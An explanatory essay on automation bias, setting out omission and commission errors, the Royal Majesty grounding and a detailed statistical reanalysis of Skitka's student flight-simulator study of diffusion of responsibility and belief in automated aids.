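# Diffusion of Responsibility and Belief in Infallible Automation as Predictors of Monitoring Errors

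## Two kinds of error in watching a machine, and three proposed causes

Many jobs now consist largely of watching a machine work. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, ships' officers supervise navigation systems, and power plant operators wait for alarms. Engineers introduced much of this automation to reduce human error, and it mostly does. But it also makes a new kind of error possible, in which a person goes along with the machine when it is wrong. Two explanations psychologists have offered are diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task once a machine shares it, and belief in infallible automation, in which they expect the machine to make no mistakes. The pairing comes largely from a flight-simulator study of the late 1990s. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on that work, Skitka found more errors among participants who said the computer aid let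 them off-load responsibility and made them more accurate.

### The errors and the words for them

An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In Skitka's simulator, a message system called the automated monitoring aid (AMA) announced events and told participants how to respond. If a gauge drifts into its red zone, the AMA displays nothing, and the participant does nothing, the miss counts as an omission error. But a single miss cannot show that the aid was the cause, since people also overlook gauges when they have no aid. To learn how many misses the aid accounts for, a researcher has to compare people who have it with people who do the same task without it.

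A person makes a commission error by following a wrong automated instruction even though other available information contradicts it. Here, the AMA displays a message that a gauge is in the red zone, the gauge itself reads normal, and the participant presses the button anyway. Verification, or checking an automated output against independent information before acting on it, would have prevented the error. Skitka's definition covers both the person who never looked at the gauge and the person who looked but followed the computer. Both count as the same error, although the first person needs a reason to look at the gauge and the second needs a reason to believe it.

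Automation bias is the usual name for the tendency behind both errors. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition already implies a cause, since a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Writers on present-day AI tend to use the term more loosely. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and they look for its sources in users, technical design and organisations. The *International AI Safety Report* of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

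Over-reliance means relying on automation when doing so makes the result worse. In an influential 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called this misuse, and they called the opposite error, neglecting automation that would have helped, disuse. Whether an act counts as over-reliance can depend on whether it is judged alone or as part of a longer record. An operator who always follows an excellent aid will err on the few occasions when the aid is wrong, but may still do better over a year than a colleague who second-guesses it. This does not justify following the aid when the same screen shows a gauge known to be accurate, as it did in the simulator. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance". They argue that it can reflect a misunderstanding of why operators fail to react, and that it encourages organisations to turn to training and new procedures, which do not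 address all the causes.

Complacency is narrower and means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. In 1981, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener had instead defined it as a state of mind, with "a low index of suspicion". The behavioural definition is easier to test, but it needs a standard for how much checking is enough. Someone who checks a very reliable system at a sensible rate will still miss an occasional failure, and that does not make them complacent. Researchers first studied *automation bias* and *complacency* as separate topics. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, concluded that they overlap and that attention plays the central part in them.

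### The Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's satellite-positioning (GPS) receiver had worked loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for wind and current.

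For more than a day, nobody on the bridge noticed that the displayed position was wrong, which resembles an omission error. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots could not verify it. Near land, there were more signs of the error. The second officer failed to see a buoy where he expected one, and lookouts reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged their reports but did not act on them. This is closer to a commission error, though the system had shown him a wrong position rather than issued a wrong order.

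The Board listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its probable cause, followed by inadequate training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. Investigators have to infer overreliance from what the instruments recorded, what the crew did, and what the crew said afterwards. The Board accordingly wrote that the chief officer "apparently assumed" that a target on his radar was the buoy he was waiting for. He later explained that the console display had made it unnecessary to confirm the sighting, which may be a true memory or a justification. The second officer's behavior is even harder to interpret. He told the master that he had seen a buoy he had not seen, and trust in the display does not by itself explain that false report.

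### Responsibility and effort in human groups

Diffusion of responsibility is the feeling of being less responsible for a task because someone or something else shares it. Social psychologists first studied it among bystanders. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had participants overhear the same emergency, in which another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85 percent tried to help, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to the supposed presence of other listeners rather than to apathy, since participants who thought others were listening could assume that someone else would help or already had.

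Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Diffusion of responsibility, which is a feeling, may be one cause of this drop in effort. Experimenters have found loafing in both physical and mental tasks, including watching for rare signals. People loaf more when nobody can identify or judge their individual contribution, or when they think the group will manage without them. One natural countermeasure is accountability, which means that a person has to justify their conduct to someone else, or expects to.

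None of this research was about computers. Applying it to automation means treating a person and an automated aid as a group of two. Many researchers in the 1990s did so, but the fit is imperfect. A committee member who shirks can go unnoticed among the others, but an operator alone at a console usually cannot, because everyone knows who was on watch. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) concede this point in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. They expect loafing with machines to come instead from the operator's sense of being dispensable.

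### Three hypotheses about who will err

In 1996, Mosier and Skitka proposed three reasons why people use automation inappropriately. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, these reasons correspond to the cognitive, social and motivational processes that psychologists had already blamed for the poor output of human groups.

The cognitive miser hypothesis holds that people accept an automated aid's answer to save mental effort, since reading the other instruments takes attention and seems unnecessary once they have an answer. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). If this fully explains the errors, almost anyone who sees the computer's answer before making up their own mind is at risk, and their opinion of computers matters rather little. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that a human adviser's answer should work as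 a shortcut in the same way. They also expect the effect to disappear when people commit to a judgement before they see the aid's. Some indirect support came from a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. But the hypothesis has trouble explaining disuse, because people quite often see an automated warning and ignore it, which a preference for shortcuts alone would not lead them to do.

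According to the authority hypothesis people follow the computer because they take it for the better judge. The ones who err should then be the ones who think most highly of the aid. This sounds like a single belief, but several different ones answer to the description:

- An infallibility belief is the belief that the system never, or almost never, makes mistakes.
- Perceived reliability is a person's estimate of how often the aid is right, and it can take any value.
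- An accuracy belief is the belief that following the aid makes one's own responses more accurate, which a person can hold about an aid they know to be faulty.
- The perfect automation schema is a general expectation, stronger in some people than in others, that machines perform almost without error. It concerns machines at large and exists before anyone has met the particular aid.

Dzindolet and colleagues add that people compare the aid with themselves. In this amended form of the authority hypothesis, the aid's perceived reliability is not enough to predict what a person will do. Someone who thinks the aid is right 80 percent of the time has a reason to defer to it if they put their own accuracy at 70 percent, but to overrule it if they put their own accuracy at 90 percent. A person can therefore have a modest opinion of the machine and still rely on it heavily.

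The diffusion of responsibility hypothesis attributes monitoring errors to low motivation. Operators who have an aid feel less answerable for the outcome and try less hard, so those who err should be those who see monitoring as partly the machine's job. Dzindolet and colleagues refine this prediction with the psychologist Shepperd's theory of social loafing, in which effort depends on whether one's work is needed for the group to succeed, whether the group's success will bring the reward, and whether the reward is worth the effort. A very good aid makes the operator's work less necessary, while fatigue, boredom and other tasks make it more burdensome. High stakes should increase effort, and Dzindolet and colleagues even suggest that misuse may not exist at all among soldiers in combat. The Royal Majesty case casts doubt on whether high stakes are enough, since the ship's officers were responsible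 for more than 1,500 lives, including their own, and still did not check.

Mental shortcuts, deference to the aid and a sense of shared responsibility are compatible explanations, and they are hard to tell apart because each could lead an operator to omit the same action. An operator who rates the aid above themselves has reason both to defer to its judgement and to think their own checking superfluous. Dzindolet and colleagues include this in their framework, in which the operator's comparison of themselves with the machine affects both trust and effort. An operator who feels dispensable will presumably also take more shortcuts to save effort.

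### What a questionnaire can show

To look for the cause of the errors, Skitka asked participants after the simulated flights to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), statements such as "The AMA allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events". Each person who had worked with the aid then had an attitude score and a count of each kind of error, from zero to six. A correlation measures how closely the scores and counts vary together.

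To compute the correlation, *r*, one subtracts the average attitude score from each person's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. One does the same with the error counts, multiplies each person's two results, and averages the products. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if people who agree more strongly also tend to err more, negative if they tend to err less, and near zero if attitude and errors have no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so an *r* of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in error counts unaccounted for. Small samples add a good deal of uncertainty. Skitka's correlations come from 39 people, and with a sample of that size, an observed 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

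Even a large and certain correlation would not show that feeling less responsible causes errors. The influence could run in the opposite direction, because participants answered after the flights. Someone who had spent an hour waiting for messages and obeying them might conclude, when asked, that the aid had taken over the responsibility. A third factor could also produce both. A student who was bored and had come only for the course credit might neglect the gauges and also readily agree that watching them was the computer's job. The wording is ambiguous too, since "off-load responsibility" can describe either a feeling of not being answerable or a division of labour in which the person remains fully answerable but has decided to let the machine do the watching.

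To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change people's sense of responsibility directly. The experimenter would randomly assign participants more or less responsibility and check that they feel the difference before comparing their errors.

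## The student flight-simulator study: how often people erred with an automated aid

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the experiment with 80 undergraduates and published it in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* The students all did the same tasks, half with the AMA and half without it. According to Aviation Today, no earlier study had directly compared cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

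### An hour at the simulator

Each student sat alone in a cubicle at a colour monitor divided into four quadrants. In the top right quadrant, a target circle drifted around, and the student used a joystick to keep it lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. This tracking task ran the whole time and demanded the steadiest attention. The quadrant below it showed a map, where a pink square, also representing the aircraft, moved from left to right and passed red and blue triangles called waypoints. At each waypoint, the student had to press a button, Alpha for red or Beta for blue, as if radioing the aircraft's position to a control tower.

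The lower left quadrant showed a set of gauges, each with a red zone at the top and bottom of its scale. When a gauge entered a red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three went red together. If the student did nothing, the gauge returned to a safe value after ten seconds, and the screen then showed no sign of the missed event. The AMA was in the top left quadrant.

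After two practice trials with feedback, the students flew eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each. These took a little over an hour in total and included 100 events, one every 40 seconds on average. Of these events, 56 involved a single gauge, 22 involved three gauges and 22 were waypoints.

The experimenters told the students who had the AMA that it could miss events or give faulty information, but that all the other instruments were 100 percent accurate. Afterwards, all of these students recalled that the gauges were accurate. On average, they estimated the AMA's reliability at about 81 or 82 percent, when it was actually 94 percent both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. Misunderstanding what the experimenters had told them is therefore unlikely to explain their errors.

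### How the experimenters built and scored the errors

The AMA worked properly on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six, where students could make omission errors, and gave a wrong instruction on another six, where they could make commission errors. The experimenters spread both kinds of failure evenly over waypoints, single gauges and three-gauge resets.

Suppose the pink square reaches a red triangle. Normally the AMA would prompt the student to press the Alpha button, but this time it displays nothing. The student is busy with the moving circle in the quadrant above and has to glance down at the map at about the right moment to notice that a response is due. It is an omission error only if the student presses nothing, because Skitka took any response, even pressing Beta by mistake, as a sign that the student had noticed the event.

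For example, a student makes a commission error by pressing the button in response to a false warning about a gauge that reads normal. The gauges are directly below the message, so the student can check them with one glance. A student who doesn't press the button is scored as correct, even if they didn't notice the message, but that can't have happened often. When the AMA was right, the students who had it responded correctly to about 94 percent of events, so they were clearly reading nearly all of its messages.

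### Missed events and false instructions

Students with the AMA missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

The students with the AMA also made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of six, but individual totals varied widely. Of the 39 students in this count, nine (23.1 percent) followed all six wrong instructions, another nine followed five, and only one followed none. In all, 29 students, about three quarters of the group, followed some of the wrong instructions but not others. A fixed attitude alone does not easily explain this, because a student who was sure the AMA never erred should have followed all six, and one who habitually verified its messages should have followed none. Something that varied from minute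 to minute, such as how demanding the tracking task was when the message appeared, probably also played a part.

Skitka writes in the NASA report that students with the AMA had "only a 65% accuracy rate" on the six unannounced events, which does not fit these results. Missing 2.44 out of six means responding to 3.56, or about 59 percent. Aviation Today's account of the published article supports the lower figure, reporting that these students missed some 41 percent of the events and the unaided students 3 percent. It also gives 65 percent as the rate of *commission* errors, which matches 3.92 out of six. The NASA report most likely gives the commission rate by mistake in a sentence about omissions. It also contains smaller inconsistencies, such as describing four waypoints in each of eight trials, which would make 32, but counting 22.

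### Why the omissions are not general inattention

The unaided students hardly missed any events, so the events were easy enough to notice and students of this kind could keep up their attention for an hour. If the students with the AMA had missed events only through boredom, or because the joystick needed attention, the unaided students should have missed about as many. Skitka concludes that the omissions do not come from "a general tendency toward complacency", by which she means inattention in general. However, complacency in the narrower sense of checking an automated system too seldom would produce this result.

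The unaided students responded to 97 percent of the six critical events but gave the correct response on only 82 percent of the 88 routine ones, although they had no messages in either case. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because a wrong button counted as a response on the critical events and as a failure on the routine ones. The critical events also included proportionally fewer single-gauge events. If wrong buttons account for much of the gap, then some of the AMA's benefit on routine events came from showing students *which* button to press, and less of it from alerting them to the event. The main comparison is unaffected because it uses the same six events and the same scoring for both groups.

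The comparison cannot identify the mechanism, since mental shortcuts, deference to the aid and a sense of shared responsibility would all produce the same missed waypoint. The AMA's silence was also informative. It announced 94 of the 100 events, so a student who took a blank quadrant to mean that nothing was happening would nearly always have been right. Skitka used the questionnaire to look for causes.

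### Commission errors without a baseline

The study has no such comparison for commission errors, because students without the AMA could not obey a false message from it. The unaided group presumably had nothing to do during the six events with false instructions, so they would have made almost no errors there. That near-zero rate is not a useful baseline, because the 65 percent combines deference to automation with a busy person's ordinary readiness to follow instructions. To separate the two, the experimenters would have needed a third group that received the same false messages from, say, a human co-pilot.

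Other researchers have measured a baseline. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25 percent of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews using equipment that sensed the engine's state automatically. The comparison is possible because a pilot can shut down an engine with or without a computer's advice. Clinicians can also prescribe drugs with or without such advice, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included control scenarios in which the researchers could count commission errors.

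Another method is to record people's answers before they see the advice. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed counting the cases in which a person abandons a right answer for the system's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, used this measure and found that wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement about 7 percent of the time. That is far below the students' 65 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The pathologists had already committed to an answer, which Dzindolet and colleagues expected to protect people from following wrong advice, whereas the students saw the computer's instruction first. The 7 percent also excludes cases in which the pathologist was already wrong, while the student figure includes everyone who followed the computer's instruction.

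### Better on average, worse when the aid fails

Despite all these errors, the students with the AMA did better overall. They averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the students without it. The totals can be broken down by type of event:

| Events | With the AMA | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the AMA was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the AMA did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
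| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | 6 (inferred) | −3.92 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka gives no separate figure for the unaided students on the six events with wrong instructions, but her total for them is consistent, to within rounding, with all six being counted as correct. Compared with the unaided students, AMA users thus handled about eleven more events correctly where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. The gain was larger than the loss mainly because the AMA was right much more often than it was wrong.

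Students with the AMA and students without it did not differ significantly in tracking. Students with the aid did not have to watch the gauges as closely, which could have left them more attention for the joystick. Either the AMA freed little attention, or the students did not use the freed attention for steering.

Skitka observes that people with the AMA performed "almost exactly at the level of reliability" of the automation, which was right on 88 percent of events. The students did some independent checking, although their score looks like a sign of blind obedience. They caught between five and six of the AMA's twelve failures but lost about five points on events where it was right. This left them less than one point above the 88 that a student would have scored by doing everything the AMA ordered and nothing else. The gauges and the map were never wrong, so a student who followed them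 throughout could have scored 100.

Studies of medical decision aids show a similar pattern. Clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) chose the right treatment 76 percent of the time on their own and 81 percent with an accurate AI prediction. Goddard and colleagues report that most research finds better overall performance with clinical decision aids, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors these aids can introduce. An average can easily hide such errors because, if an aid is nearly always right, a study of ordinary cases will include few of its failures, and people who use the aid will look better than those who don't.

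Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. In the simulator, the AMA added about 0.13 correct responses for each event on which it was right and removed about 0.52 for each event on which it failed. At those rates, its net benefit would have disappeared if it had failed on about one event in five, rather than the actual 12 in 100. This assumes that the students would have behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, but they might well have checked it more.

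Whether the AMA did more good than harm also depends on how serious each error is. A score out of 100 gives a missed waypoint and an obeyed false instruction equal weight, which is reasonable in a simulator. In an aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine in response to a false warning is much worse than forgetting a radio call. On the students' figures, the AMA did more harm than good if the errors people made when it failed were more than about 1.8 times as serious as errors on routine events.

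## What went with more errors: the correlations in the flight-simulator study

Skitka compared students' error counts with their questionnaire answers to find out why some erred far more often than others. Error counts correlated most clearly with accuracy belief and off-loaded responsibility, while the correlations with difficulty, effort and perceived reliability were weaker or less clear.

### The questionnaire

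Skitka averaged the ratings of related statements to form scales. The difficulty scale combined four statements: the tasks were difficult, the student felt nervous about their performance, it was hard to concentrate, and the student was very comfortable with the task. She reversed the scores on the last statement so that a high score always meant difficulty. The scale measures unease as well as difficulty, so a calm student and a nervous one who found the gauges equally hard to watch would get different scores.

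The effort scale asked students whether they tried on every trial to improve their tracking, respond faster to waypoints, and respond faster to gauges. None of its three statements was about verification. The fastest way to respond to a gauge was to press the button as soon as the AMA's message appeared, so a student could honestly report high effort without checking any messages.

Accuracy belief and off-loaded responsibility each had two statements, one for gauges and one for waypoints. The accuracy statements were in the past tense, such as "The AMA helped me to respond more accurately to the waypoint task", so the students were judging the hour just past, not computers in general. The students also estimated how often the AMA had failed to announce an event and how often it had given a wrong instruction.

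Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of how consistently people answer the statements in a scale. It rises with the number of statements and the average correlation between them, up to a maximum of 1. The alphas were 0.85 for difficulty, 0.86 for effort, 0.95 for accuracy belief and 0.96 for off-loaded responsibility, all high by the usual standards. For a scale of two statements with equally spread scores, alpha equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between them, so an alpha of 0.96 means that the two responsibility statements correlated at about 0.92. It isn't very surprising that students answered them similarly, since the statements differ only in the task they name. Alpha doesn't measure what the students took "off-load responsibility" to mean.

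### The correlations

The table gives the correlations for the 39 students. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from each correlation and the number of students.

| Student's answer | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The AMA improved my accuracy | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.59 (0.34 to 0.76) |
| The AMA let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.66 (0.44 to 0.81) |
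| Estimated share of events the AMA missed | −0.32 (−0.58 to 0.00) | −0.28 (−0.55 to 0.04) |
| Estimated share of wrong instructions | −0.35 (−0.60 to −0.04) | −0.44 (−0.66 to −0.14) |
| Effort | 0.22 (−0.10 to 0.50) | 0.05 (−0.27 to 0.36) |

Skitka also correlated errors with difficulty, but the digitised copy of her table is missing one pair of figures. The pair 0.22 and 0.05 almost certainly belongs to effort, not difficulty, because she links more commission errors to finding the task easy in her text. That would make no sense if difficulty and commission errors correlated at 0.05. She mentions no such link for omission errors.

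Off-loaded responsibility has the strongest correlation in the table, 0.66 with commission errors. Squaring it gives 0.44, so differences in this attitude go along with 44 percent of the variation in how many false instructions students obeyed. That is a lot in psychology for two questionnaire statements. The share for accuracy belief is 35 percent. For omission errors, the share is only 19 percent for both attitudes.

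These figures compare students with each other, and Skitka reports no average for either attitude. Most students may therefore have disagreed that the AMA had let them off-load responsibility, with those who answered 3 making more errors than those who answered 1. A cause that affects everyone equally also would not show up in a correlation. If having an aid made all 39 students feel less responsible to the same degree, this could have produced many errors and no correlation.

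The results for effort do not support social loafing. If students erred because they were making less effort, effort and errors should correlate negatively, but both correlations are slightly positive and could easily be due to chance. Loafing should also make students with an aid report less effort than students without one. Skitka found no significant difference between the two groups, although with about 40 students in each, she could have missed a modest one. The effort scale is also a poor test of loafing, since a student who had stopped checking the gauges could still have been trying to respond faster.

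Students who found the task easy obeyed the most false instructions. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the cognitive miser hypothesis, in which people take shortcuts because the task overloads them, so that those who struggle most should make the most of these errors. Perhaps comfortable students saw less need to check, while nervous ones looked at everything. It is also possible that obeying the AMA made the task easy, and that students who checked its messages found the task harder because they kept running into contradictions. But if the aid generally made the work feel easier, students who had it should have rated the tasks as less difficult than students without it, and Skitka found no significant difference there either.

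### How precise the figures are

To calculate a confidence interval, a statistician converts the correlation with Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. The sampling error of *z* is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. For 39 people, this is one sixth. A correlation of 0.66 becomes a *z* of 0.793, and 1.96 standard deviations either way gives a range from 0.466 to 1.119, which converts back to correlations from 0.44 to 0.81. The method assumes both measures have roughly bell-shaped distributions, which is only approximately true of error counts that run from zero to six.

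The true correlation between off-loaded responsibility and commission errors could therefore be moderate or very strong. The two attitudes also can't be ranked, since 0.59 and 0.66 are well within each other's intervals. Off-loading correlates more strongly with commission errors (0.66) than with omission errors (0.44), but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. One would expect the opposite pattern, because someone who leaves the monitoring to the AMA should above all miss what the AMA misses. Six opportunities for each kind of error also give only a rough measure of how error-prone a student is, which usually makes correlations look weaker than they are.

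Skitka tested six predictors against two kinds of error, for twelve correlations in all. If the true correlations were all zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. The tests are not independent, because they use the same students and several related questions, but the risk of a false positive is still much higher than 5 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 39 people, a correlation then has to reach about 0.45 to count as significant, up from about 0.32. The two attitudes' correlations with commission errors are well above that threshold, but their correlations with omission errors, at 0.44, are just below it.

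The omission results still have some value, because the correction is strict and the 1996 hypotheses predicted both correlations. But the evidence linking these attitudes to commission errors is much firmer than the evidence linking them to omission errors. However, the study has no unaided comparison group for commission errors, so the stronger correlations are with the errors that are harder to attribute to automation.

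### Whether doubt went with fewer errors

The students' estimates of how often the AMA failed correlate negatively with their errors. Taken at face value, this means that students who thought the AMA failed more often made fewer errors, as one would expect if doubt makes people check. But Skitka concludes the opposite, writing that the students who considered the AMA most reliable "were the least likely to make errors of omission and commission". She calls the results as a whole "somewhat contradictory".

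The −0.44 in the table could support either reading, depending on how the researchers coded the students' answers. Suppose a trusting student estimates that the AMA missed 5 percent of events, a sceptical student estimates 30 percent, and the trusting student makes more errors. The estimates and the errors then correlate negatively. If a researcher subtracts each estimate from 100 to get the AMA's perceived reliability, the scores become 95 and 70, and the correlation is just as strong but positive. The −0.44 therefore means that sceptical students obeyed fewer false instructions if the data file contained failure rates, but that trusting students did if it contained reliabilities.

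The correlations seem more likely to have used failure rates. The table's labels refer to the percentage of events the AMA missed and the percentage on which it gave an inappropriate instruction, and Skitka describes the measure the same way in the text. This reading also removes the contradiction, because students who thought well of the aid, by any measure, made more errors. The mistake would then be in the text, which would have treated a high failure score as a high reliability score. But Skitka did convert the estimates at some point, since she reports the averages as reliabilities of 81.35 and 81.89 percent. She may have used the converted scores for the correlations too and left the old labels on the table. She also noticed that the result was odd and kept her interpretation, as she might have done if she had checked the coding. Only the original data could show which scores she used.

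Careful checking could lead to either result, so it doesn't help much to ask which makes more sense. Students who verify the AMA's messages will discover false ones that students who obey without looking will miss, so checkers would report more failures and make fewer errors. But most students thought the AMA was much less reliable than it was. A student who checked every event and kept a good count would have put its reliability at about 94 percent on each measure, well above the group's average. In that case, checkers would give higher estimates of reliability than the others and still make fewer errors.

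### Accuracy, reliability and infallibility

Few if any of the students believed that the AMA was infallible. Three of the 40 who used it described it as 100 percent reliable, but they also estimated that it had failed on some occasions, so Skitka kept them in the analysis. Errors were far more common than this belief. Nine students obeyed every false instruction, and at least six of them must have known that the AMA was imperfect.

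Skitka does not report how widely the estimates varied, so some students may still have thought that the AMA *almost* never erred. On average, students estimated its accuracy at about 81 percent for announcing events and 82 percent for giving correct instructions. Multiplying these averages suggests that they thought it handled about two events in three correctly, though this is rough because the product of two averages need not equal the average of the products. The true figure was 88 in 100. The typical student therefore greatly underestimated the AMA, but still obeyed about four of its six false instructions.

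Such underestimates are common. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier studies in which people rated imperfect automation below its actual reliability. The paper suggests that the perfect automation schema may be responsible, because people who expect a machine to be flawless give its errors too much weight. It also cites a threshold of about 70 to 75 percent reliability, below which people may be worse off with an aid than without one. If the students' combined estimate had been right, the AMA would have been below that threshold.

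Accuracy belief, by contrast, was largely justified, since students with the AMA did better on the routine events than students without it. A student could also hold this belief while having a low opinion of the aid. Suppose a student would notice 80 of 100 events alone, and the AMA announces half of the other 20. The student will do better with the aid, provided they keep looking at the gauges.

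The correlations are weak evidence for the authority hypothesis because none of the statements was about whether the AMA's judgement was better than the student's own, or whether the student would believe it over a gauge. The accuracy-belief statements come closest, but a student could agree with them simply because the AMA's messages were useful reminders.

People may also act against the opinions they give on a questionnaire when a message appears. Aviation Today describes an experiment in which pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them during preparation of five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs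 it would be safer to leave the engine running. A general belief that such messages are always right therefore does not explain why they shut it down.

Aviation Today raises the possibility of self-doubt. A pilot who has not been following events closely may conclude that they missed something rather than that the machine made a mistake. Students in the simulator had a particular reason to think this way, because the gauges reset themselves after ten seconds. A student who read a false warning and then saw a normal gauge could have supposed that they had looked too late. If they then acted on the warning, they would have made a commission error even though they had checked the gauge, believed it, and had no great faith in the computer.

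### Answers that came after the errors

Because the students answered after the flights, their errors could have shaped their answers, especially about how accurate they believed the AMA was. Skitka mentions feedback on performance only for the practice trials. If there was none afterwards, a student who followed a false instruction without looking at the gauge had no way of discovering the mistake, and the AMA's advice would have seemed correct throughout. A student who checked would have found several errors in the AMA's instructions and might have rated it as less accurate. The students' errors, or the lack of checking behind them, would then have produced the belief in the AMA's accuracy.

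The belief could also accurately reflect how much each student had relied on the aid. A student who relied heavily on the AMA should have benefited more from it on the 88 events where it was right and made more errors of both kinds on the twelve where it failed. That student should also agree more strongly that the AMA improved their accuracy. The correlation would then have little to do with mistaken beliefs, because the students who made the most errors would also be the ones the AMA had helped most.

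If students took "off-load responsibility" to mean a division of labour, its correlation with errors mainly shows that people who left the monitoring to the AMA missed what the AMA missed, which nearly restates the error. Still, students who answered this way must have known that they had left the gauges to the AMA, so their errors were not just unnoticed lapses of attention.

Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, avoided the problem of timing by experimentally changing people's trust in a machine. In a simulated airport security task, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and could choose to use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener affected both whether students used it and how they monitored it. The wish to reduce mental effort, measured with a questionnaire, had no significant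 effect on either.

This makes it more plausible that people's opinion of a machine can influence how they watch it, and that the correlations in the flight simulator do not all come from students judging the AMA by their own conduct. But trust in a screener is not the same as accuracy belief, and Drzakowski did not vary how responsible the students felt. The result for mental effort is also weaker evidence than the result for trust, because people may not know how much they want to save effort or may not want to admit it to a researcher.

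### Two attitudes or one

The statements about accuracy and those about responsibility both describe something the AMA did for the student and name the same two tasks, and the students rated them at the same sitting. Someone who liked the AMA, or who tends to agree with questionnaire statements, would score high on both scales. The two attitudes may therefore be practically the same, in which case the shares of 35 and 44 percent describe mostly the same variation and cannot be added together.

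The standard way to separate overlapping predictors is a joint regression, which estimates how much each one contributes when the other stays constant. Skitka reports neither a joint regression nor the correlation between the two scales, but one can work out what different correlations would imply. If *c* is the correlation between the scales, and all scores are in standard deviations, the weights for predicting commission errors are:

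- accuracy belief: (0.59 − 0.66*c*)/(1 − *c*²)
- off-loaded responsibility: (0.66 − 0.59*c*)/(1 − *c*²)

If *c*, the correlation between the two attitudes, is 0.5, the weights are 0.35 for accuracy belief and 0.49 for off-loaded responsibility. Each attitude then helps predict commission errors even when the other is taken into account, and together they account for about 53 percent of the variation in those errors. If *c* is 0.89, the weight for accuracy belief falls to about zero, and it adds almost nothing to the prediction from off-loaded responsibility. Accuracy belief would then correlate with errors only because people who hold it also tend to off-load responsibility.

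The two scales could correlate as highly as 0.89 with statements this similar, though that would be surprising, since the two pairs of statements cover different things. Knowing the exact value would not help much with only 39 students. If the scales correlated at 0.8, for example, each regression weight would have a margin of error of about 0.4 in either direction, too wide to tell which attitude matters more. Both attitudes correlate with omission errors at 0.44, so a regression would give them equal weights however strongly they correlate with each other.

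### Skitka's interpretation

Skitka calculated the correlations "to explore possible explanations" and did not present them as proof of a cause. Her discussion of the experiment relies on the comparison between students with and without the AMA. According to Aviation Today, the article published in 1999 offers four reasons why computers might make people less vigilant: a preference for the least mental effort, social loafing, diffusion of responsibility, and the tendency to treat a computer as an authority.

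Of the four explanations, diffusion of responsibility fits the questionnaire results best. It is the only one that students rated fairly directly, and it has the strongest correlation in the table. The effort scale does not support social loafing. Accuracy belief gives the authority explanation some indirect support, but the students' low estimates of the AMA's reliability give it very little. No scale measured the preference for saving mental effort, unless that is what students meant by off-loading responsibility.

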